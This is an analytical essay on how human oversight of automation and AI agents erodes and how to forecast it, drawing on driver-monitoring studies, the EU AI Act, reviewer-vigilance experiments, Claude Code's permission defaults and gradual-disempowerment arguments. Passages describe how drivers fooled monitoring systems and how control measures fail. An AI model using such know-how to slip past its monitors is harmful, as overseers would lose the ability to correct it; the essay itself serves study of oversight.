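| Average time until an alert | Nearly a minute | 5 to 8 seconds |
| Average time between alerts when drivers tried to fool the system | More than 5 minutes | More than 2 minutes |

AAA also reports that drivers were engaged about five times as much when cameras monitored them. This figure mostly restates the difference in alert times, because the researchers counted five seconds of engagement for every alert. It does not show that ordinary drivers would pay five times as much attention.

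The second row of the table matters more for long-term use. The researchers used no tools, only small movements of the wheel, head and eyes, and in three of the four cars they could stay distracted for longer in the later sessions. AAA attributes this to practice. The researchers learned within days, much as new Tesla drivers learned to cut reminders short in their first weeks. Cameras were still harder to fool.

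Cameras that monitor drivers can fail to detect distraction. In two fatal crashes in 2024, cars using Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit stationary cars on motorways at night. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's screen. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), each brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away most of the time without triggering it. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight. That driver was also speeding and impaired, so better monitoring alone might not have prevented the crash.

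Counting how much of the last minute a driver spent looking away would close the first gap. Another approach is to give drivers more to do. Autopilot switched off its steering when drivers tried to adjust it, which NHTSA thinks could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Some other systems let the driver steer a little without switching off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars with these systems were 40–48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free in situations that most people would find unnerving. These are survey answers, and cautious people may have bought different cars from less cautious people.

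### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

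The law also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It doesn't specify how to measure this, and it sets no minimum for the share of errors caught or the time spent on each case.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested training about the bias on people in a flight simulator. The training reduced the mistakes people made by following wrong advice, but not the problems they overlooked because the automation had not flagged them.

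The same experiment found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. That finding bears on Article 14's stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, the rule requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each misses 40% of false matches and they work independently, both will miss only 16%, but the figure stays at 40% if the second person just agrees with the first. Most of the rule's benefit therefore depends on the checks being separate, which a busy office could easily neglect.

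None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moves the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives organisations 16 more months to form habits before the law requires checks, though it is not strictly a relaxation of oversight because the duties had not yet taken effect.

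### Remedies tested in experiments

Airports already plant errors by using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The screener then learns whether she spotted them. A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner suggests why this could help. Volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools missed 30% of the tools when 1% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 7% when half did.

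Suppose a reviewer of an AI agent's work behaves like these volunteers, and 1% of the items she sees are harmful. Raising that share to 10% takes ten planted errors for every 100 real items, which increases her workload by a tenth. She then catches 84% of real errors instead of 70%, which amounts to one more error caught for about every 700 real items. Each extra catch requires her to review about 70 planted errors, which is little work to stop an error that would delete a database but a lot to stop one that would misname a variable.

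She would also reject more harmless items. Wolfe's group later found that seeing more targets makes people readier to report one but no better at telling targets from other objects, a change that signal detection theory describes as a shift in criterion alone. The group also found a more practical method: short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback, after which people kept a better criterion when targets became rare again. Feedback may also have helped the programmers who tested agents' code for Dissanayake and colleagues.

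Rotating reviewers is a common remedy for fatigue, but a large trial of a related idea found no benefit. In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the second reader go through some batches in reverse order, so that the two would be most tired on different cases. Among about 1.2 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% without it. Rotation might still keep two people from developing habits of their own, as the pilots in the Bedford crash did, but one crash is weak evidence for that.

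Having the same person alternate between monitoring a task and doing it manually looks more promising. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues returned a task to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a simulated flight, and people monitored the automation better afterwards. The drawback is that people spend those ten minutes doing work that the automation was supposed to save them.

A system can also require a reviewer to decide before she sees the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. All three designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's advice and an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped those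 who enjoy thinking hard.

Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's can also make them reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. When the AI is usually right, recording an answer first could do more harm than good.

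Apart from the breast-screening trial, most of these experiments lasted hours or less, so they cannot show whether a remedy would still help after months of use. The remedy's effect could fade over time, as attention does.

### Checks that exist only on paper

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that such rules can do harm. He found that people often cannot do the oversight the rules assume, yet the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable and gives the organisation somebody to blame. On this view, a law that demands a human check may speed up automation, because officials approve systems they would otherwise have refused.

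The Tesla crashes support part of this objection, since the drivers had satisfied the car's monitoring and still did not react to hazards in plain view. Better sensors reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people supervise automation, told Fortune (2024) that monitoring technology is "still not going to force you to pay attention." She points out that a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else.

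A rule could instead require evidence that reviewers catch errors. Suppose a regulator plants 20 errors and passes any reviewer who catches at least eight. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would pass about 98% of the time, and one who catches 20% would pass about 3% of the time. The test would distinguish attentive reviewers from those who barely read, which an approval log cannot do. But the planted errors would have to look like real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the test, as drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

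## How to forecast when human oversight will be relaxed

Accidents, safeguards and laws can slow or reverse the relaxation of oversight, so a forecast has to allow for change in both directions. Forecasters can take starting rates from the findings on developers, drivers, airlines and traders. These rates differ by a factor of almost 30, so the hard part is deciding which setting a new case resembles.

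### Choosing an event and a unit of exposure

A useful forecast names an event and a date, such as a product no longer asking for approval by default before 2029. A prediction that people will trust AI more is too vague to score. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It argues that developers can choose the user's role independently of the agent's capabilities. If so, a user's move from approver to observer is usually somebody's decision, and it leaves a record in release notes or settings.

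A forecast should name the product, the customers, the type of action and the source that will settle the question, and state whether a later reversal counts. When Claude Code's default changed in August 2026, Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic had planned to change their default by about September, but on October 22 it still described that change as yet to come. A prediction that "Claude Code will stop asking by default by September 30" could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on whether Enterprise customers counted.

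The right unit for measuring exposure to automation depends on the event being forecast. The number of prompts suits forecasts of a reviewer's attention within a session, and the number of sessions suits forecasts of the permissions a user grants. Months since launch make more sense for a product's default, and years for a law or a fleet of aircraft.

Converting sessions into calendar time requires an assumption about how often people use the tool. A user who has had 50 sessions with Claude Code needs 700 more to reach 750. At 20 hours a week, the average Anthropic reports, that takes 35 weeks if each session lasts an hour. At one session each working day, it takes 140 weeks, or nearly three years.

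### Turning findings into rates

In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the decline is exponential, meaning that it loses the same fraction with every prompt, its half-life is

50 × ln 2 / ln(17/5) ≈ 28 prompts

A reviewer who starts at 17% would then catch 8.5% of dangerous commands after 28 prompts and about 4% after 56.

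The half-life is only an illustration, because its two endpoints are broad groups of testers. If the late group had seen an average of 75 more prompts than the early group, the half-life would be 42 prompts. If attention levels off at a catch rate of 4% rather than zero, the half-life would be about 14 prompts. Attention may also partly recover by the next morning, which the half-life does not account for.

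A straight line fitted to a share that is rising towards 100% eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. Fitting the line to the share's log-odds avoids this. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, −1.4 at 20% and +1.4 at 80%. A rise of 0.1 in the log-odds adds about 2.5 percentage points to a share near 50%, and less to a share nearer 0 or 100%.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The log-odds rose by 0.98 over 3.9 doublings of experience, or about 0.25 per doubling. At this rate, the share would reach 50% at around 2,300 sessions.

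This figure also depends on the average number of sessions assumed for the newer users, who are a broad group. If they averaged 10 sessions instead of 50, the rise was spread over 6.2 doublings, or 0.16 per doubling. Heavy users may also have preferred automatic approval from the start, so the 0.25 describes the difference between groups, and any one user may change more slowly.

Log-odds also make it possible to compare settings that researchers measured in different ways.

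| Measure | Change | Period | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users with a rule that allows some shell commands | About 1 point a week, near 50% | Mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| Approval of AI agents' pull requests | 30.7% to 41.7% | January to July 2025 | 1.0 |
| American adults who have used ChatGPT | 18% to 34% | 2023 to 2025 | 0.4 |
| Automated share of US futures trading | 65% to 70% | Two years, to 2016–18 | 0.1 |
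| US drivers not afraid to ride in a self-driving car | 25% to 39% | 2016 to 2025 | 0.07 |

Only the first two rows concern people's checking. The others show how fast acceptance or automation grew, which may set an upper or lower bound on how fast people relax their checking but doesn't measure it. The fastest rates come from the shortest periods. If the first rate lasted a year, the share of users with such a rule would rise from 50% to 89%. It probably won't last, because Claude Code's automated check sets aside the broadest of these rules while it runs, and users who start with the new default have less need to write any.

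People can relax their oversight at different rates even for similar products. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose by 9.1 percentage points between the earlier and later reviews of Copilot's code, by 3.8 for Devin's and by 1.8 for Codex's, but fell by 1.4 for Cursor's. Only the rise for Copilot was clearly larger than chance would explain.

### Relaxation and tightening together

A forecast that includes only relaxation will always end at 100%, given enough time. A simple way to allow for reversals is to use two rates. Let a be the yearly rate at which products (or teams, or people) that still check fully relax, and b the yearly rate at which relaxed ones tighten again. If all of them start out checking fully, the relaxed share after t years is

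share(t) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the relaxed share is 38% after one year and settles at a / (a + b), or 83%. Individual products still switch at that point, but the share stays constant because as many tighten oversight each year as relax it.

The table keeps a at 0.5 and varies b.

| Tightening rate (b) | After 1 year | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
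| 0.02 | 39% | 89% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 61% | 63% |

The tightening rate hardly affects the first year but largely determines the long run. Most studies of AI agents cover less than a year, so they can support a forecast for next year but not a claim about whether most people will eventually stop checking.

The 28% of code reviewers who became less approving in Yu and colleagues' data are a poor basis for estimating b, because the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. One different decision in either half would change that half's approval rate by about 12 percentage points. For a reviewer with 17 reviews whose chance of approving stays at one third, random variation alone would give the change between halves a standard deviation of about 23 points, close to the 25 observed across all reviewers. Many of the 28% may therefore not have become stricter at all, and some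 of the 52% who seemed to relax may not have changed either.

The model also assumes that everyone relaxes at the same rate. Suppose half of all teams relax at 0.9 a year, the other half at 0.1, and none tighten. The average is still 0.5, but after five years 69% have relaxed, compared with 92% if every team had the average rate. The faster teams tend to relax first, so the average rate among the remaining teams falls over time. A forecaster who fits a single rate to the first year of a new product will therefore tend to predict too much relaxation later.

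Oversight also tightens more suddenly than the formula implies. After an accident, a regulator or company may restore checks everywhere on the same day, as California did when it suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. The formula can therefore be right on average over many years but badly wrong for any given year.

### Adjusting for the circumstances

A rate taken from one setting needs adjusting before being used in another. The circumstances that seem to matter most are stakes, reversibility, liability, competition and substitute checks.

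High stakes slow changes to formal rules more reliably than changes in individual habits. Regulators kept a second pilot on duty in cruise, but Wu and colleagues' survey found that developers of safety-critical systems approved more without close review. Oversight can also differ within a single task, depending on whether an action can be reversed. Claude Code's automated check targets irreversible and destructive actions, and is designed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to send them has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command herself. Oversight of such a product may relax almost completely for routine actions and hardly at all for a few others, so a forecast should specify which actions it covers.

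Liability gives organisations a reason to keep a person involved if they would have to pay for that person's absence, though it can also preserve checks that exist only on paper. This pressure is currently weak in Europe, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and the AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses do not start until December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that if anything requires a human fallback to work in practice before then, it will be contracts.

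Competition usually leads companies to relax oversight sooner, since checking takes time and customers notice delays. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand control to AI systems. That disadvantage exists only if oversight costs a company more than the losses it prevents. Knight Capital, for example, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes for lack of a simple check. Competition is most dangerous when others bear the losses from a company's mistakes.

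People also relax their oversight sooner when an automated check is a good substitute for the human one. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. On these figures, a company loses almost no protection by removing the person. However, the experiment didn't cover dangers that only someone who knows the project would recognise.

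### A worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 a software company sells an AI agent that pays a business's suppliers and asks an employee to approve each payment. The forecast is whether, before the end of 2028, the software company will change the default for new customers so that an automated check approves ordinary payments instead of an employee.

Claude Code launched as a preview in February 2025 and changed its default 18 months later, a rate of 0.67 changes a year. It was chosen as a comparison because its default changed, so this is too high as a general rate. If two similar agents had kept asking for approval over the same 18 months, the rate across all three would be one change in 4.5 years of use, or 0.22 a year.

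Oversight was relaxed slowly in the dispute over the third person in the Boeing 737's cockpit. Of five airlines whose arrangements are well documented, three had settled on two-person cockpit crews by 1979. Counting from the aircraft's certification in 1967, that is three changes in 49 airline-years, or 0.06 changes per airline per year.

A rate of 0.2 a year lies between the two, and is close to the coding rate after allowing for the agents that did not change. The forecaster then multiplies this rate by a factor for each circumstance. These factors are judgements, and they serve mainly to show the forecaster's reasoning.

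| Circumstance | Reason | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes and reversibility | A payment to a fraudster is hard to recover | 0.5 |
| Liability | Auditors want a named employee to have approved each payment | 0.7 |
| Competition | Rival products promise to save the same staff time | 1.5 |
| Substitute checks | Software can match invoices to orders and cap each payment | 1.5 |

Multiplied together, they come to about 0.8, which lowers the rate from 0.2 to 0.16 a year. The chance of at least one change in two years is then 1 − e^(−0.16 × 2), or 27%. The 737's rate would give 9%, and Claude Code's uncorrected rate would give 66%. A fair forecast is about 27%, with a plausible range from 9% to 66%.

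The forecast changes little over so short a period if we allow for oversight being tightened again. If b is 0.1, there is a 25% chance that the default has been relaxed and is still relaxed at the end of 2028.

The factors affect the forecast about as much as the comparison does. The central forecast would be 59% without the two factors that slow the change, and 13% without the two that speed it up. A forecaster could also count the same factor twice. Claude Code's makers faced competition and had a substitute check too, so a forecaster who starts from the coding rate should raise it only if those factors are stronger for payments.

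### Whether aviation or coding agents make the better comparison

How soon oversight is relaxed depends mainly on who can make the change and what they have to replace. Anthropic could change its default with an update, without permission from a regulator or a union. Its customers didn't have to buy anything and could switch back. An airline that wanted a smaller crew needed permission from both its regulator and its union, and often needed new aircraft.

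Coding agents are the better comparison for the payment agent's default, since one company can decide alone. The 737 is a better comparison for forecasting whether half of the agent's customers will have stopped requiring an employee to sign off on payments. Each customer would have to change its own accounting rules and satisfy its auditors, and perhaps its bank and insurer, so a forecast near 9% for the same two years would be reasonable. The two events could be many years apart, even though they concern the same software.

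Comparisons with aviation and with coding agents are biased in different ways. Aviation has complete histories, including those of airlines that held out, but they come from a period when every change involved heavy equipment and strong unions. Coding agents are recent and similar to other AI products, but their record is short and their users are unusual, because programmers can test an agent's work and undo most mistakes, whereas an accountant cannot test a payment. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through its developer interface, and it cautions that its findings from Claude Code may not apply in other fields.

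Markets fall in between. Trading firms could automate their own orders without anyone's permission, and they did so over decades. Trading is a useful third comparison for work that a company controls itself but where one mistake can be very expensive.

### Whether faster AI brings faster relaxation

The capabilities of AI agents are improving much faster than any of the human habits in this comparison change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold every year. If oversight relaxed in step with capability, a forecast based on last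 year's behaviour would already be out of date.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue instead that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes, though they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

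The two positions are about different stages of the same process, so the time each stage takes can be added together. Suppose a company will drop a check only once agents can handle tasks eight times as long as today's, which takes three doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, that takes 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it takes about 11. If the company then needs three months to change its product, faster progress cuts the total from 24 months to 14. If it needs five years to change its contracts, staffing and rules, the total falls only from 81 months to 71.

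Claude Code's usage records offer some evidence on which stage is slower. At the end of 2025, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work were doubling in length roughly every three and a half months, almost the same pace as METR's time horizons. But the growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, and after mid-January the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. For ordinary users, then, the limit was habit rather than capability, which fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues. The company later removed part of that limit in one day by changing the default, so organisational change isn't always slow.

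Oversight can also fall as agents become more capable, even if people's attitudes don't change. On Anthropic's developer interface, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If people hand over longer tasks as agents improve, average checking per action will fall even if everyone supervises each kind of task as before. Experienced users may also bring the more complex tasks, which would explain some of the gap between 87% and 67%.

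Time horizons are themselves an uncertain input to a forecast:

- The trend is sturdier than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
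- Equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- Judgement lags behind. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.
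- Workplaces are messier than tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's, at an 80% success rate.

A forecaster can use an agent's capability to judge when a company could drop a check with few visible failures, but should estimate separately how long the company will then take to drop it. Good results on checkable tasks may also lead people to relax their oversight of open-ended ones, where the agent is weaker and its errors are harder to see.

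### What others have forecast

Published forecasts that oversight will be relaxed are rare, and most give no date. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners interviewed described human approval as the current norm, and many expected people to move to supervising from a distance. One, from the energy industry, said that as confidence in a system builds, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human." Another, who worked on defence surveillance, described lethal decisions as an exception because national law requires a human to be responsible for them. These answers suggest a direction but give no rate, and nobody could later show that they were wrong.

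In February 2026, Anthropic made the more specific prediction that the rate at which users interrupt Claude Code would level off as they settled into a stable way of supervising it. It saw signs of this among the most experienced users, but there were too few of them to be sure. In the two-rate model, leveling off would mean that users are nearing their long-run share. Anthropic did not say when the rate would level off or at what value.

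The most far-reaching forecast is Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could gradually, and in effect irreversibly, lose influence over economies and governments as AI replaces human work. In their account, these institutions serve people partly because they depend on that work, so people lose influence when it is replaced, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The losses reinforce each other, since companies that profit from automation can use their money to shape the laws and opinions that might have restrained it.

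The argument is about human influence in general, not only checking a system's work, but in the two-rate model it means that a rises over time and b falls. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect to automate a task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that long use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which poor oversight affects how developers train later systems. An organisation without people who can check a system's work cannot easily resume checking after an accident. If b fell from 0.1 to 0.02 for this reason, the long-run relaxed share in the example would rise from 83% to 96%.

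The historical cases show that b does not have to fall. American regulators made flight engineers compulsory on large airliners decades after autopilots appeared, and imposed new limits on trading algorithms after the flash crash. In both cases, though, plenty of people still knew how to do the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason. They all assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence, but a serious accident or public backlash could interrupt it. The disagreement would be easier to settle if supporters of either view published yearly estimates of a and b for particular industries.

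### Scoring the forecast

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better. The 27% forecast that the payment agent's default will change by the end of 2028 scores 0.53 if it does and 0.07 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

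One event cannot show whether the method works. Suppose a forecaster follows 30 similar products, each with a 27% chance of changing. About eight should change, and anything from 3 to 13 would be unsurprising. If the 737's rate were right, probably 6 or fewer would change. If Claude Code's rate were right, probably at least 15 would. Thirty products would be enough to reject at least one of the two comparisons. But companies copy each other, so 30 products provide less evidence than 30 independent cases would.

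A forecast of AI capabilities shows how difficult scoring can be, even when done carefully. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is close to her median. But METR had by then added longer and harder tasks, so the two numbers aren't fully comparable. Cotra's forecast could still be checked against the result because it gave a range and a date. Forecasts of oversight should also specify the version of the measure, because companies redefine their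 settings and statistics even more often.

Companies' announced plans should be scored as forecasts too. An announcement that a default will change within a month is strong evidence that it will eventually change, but weaker evidence of when. A forecast that gave Claude Code's Enterprise default a 95% chance of changing by mid-September would have scored 0.90, close to the worst possible score, because the default had not changed by then.

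### Indicators to watch

Before a default or a law changes, some figures can show that people are starting to relax their oversight. The table gives the latest published value for each, all from Anthropic.

| Indicator | Latest value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% | The new default gives users less reason to bypass checks |
| Agents' actions that appear to have a human involved | 73% | A model estimated this, and cannot see reviews that happen later |
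| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% | Attentive and inattentive users can have the same rate |
| Planted dangerous commands that people stop | 13.6% | Testers were not working on their own projects |

The first indicator probably gives the earliest warning, because when many users already avoid a check, its maker can remove it with little resistance.

Trends in these figures are easy to misread. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter, gave an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's prompts. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of prompts that users rejected more than halved, from 7% to 3%. But the earlier figure may have covered different prompts or users, and the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal.

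Signs of tightening are just as important and harder to find, because companies seldom announce that customers have switched a check back on. Claude Code tightens oversight in a small way by going back to asking the user if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The share of sessions in which this happens would directly measure how often oversight returns to people, but Anthropic has not published it. Outside software, useful signs include whether contracts require a named reviewer, whether insurers charge less when a person checks the work, and whether employers still train new staff to do the work they are supposed to oversee.
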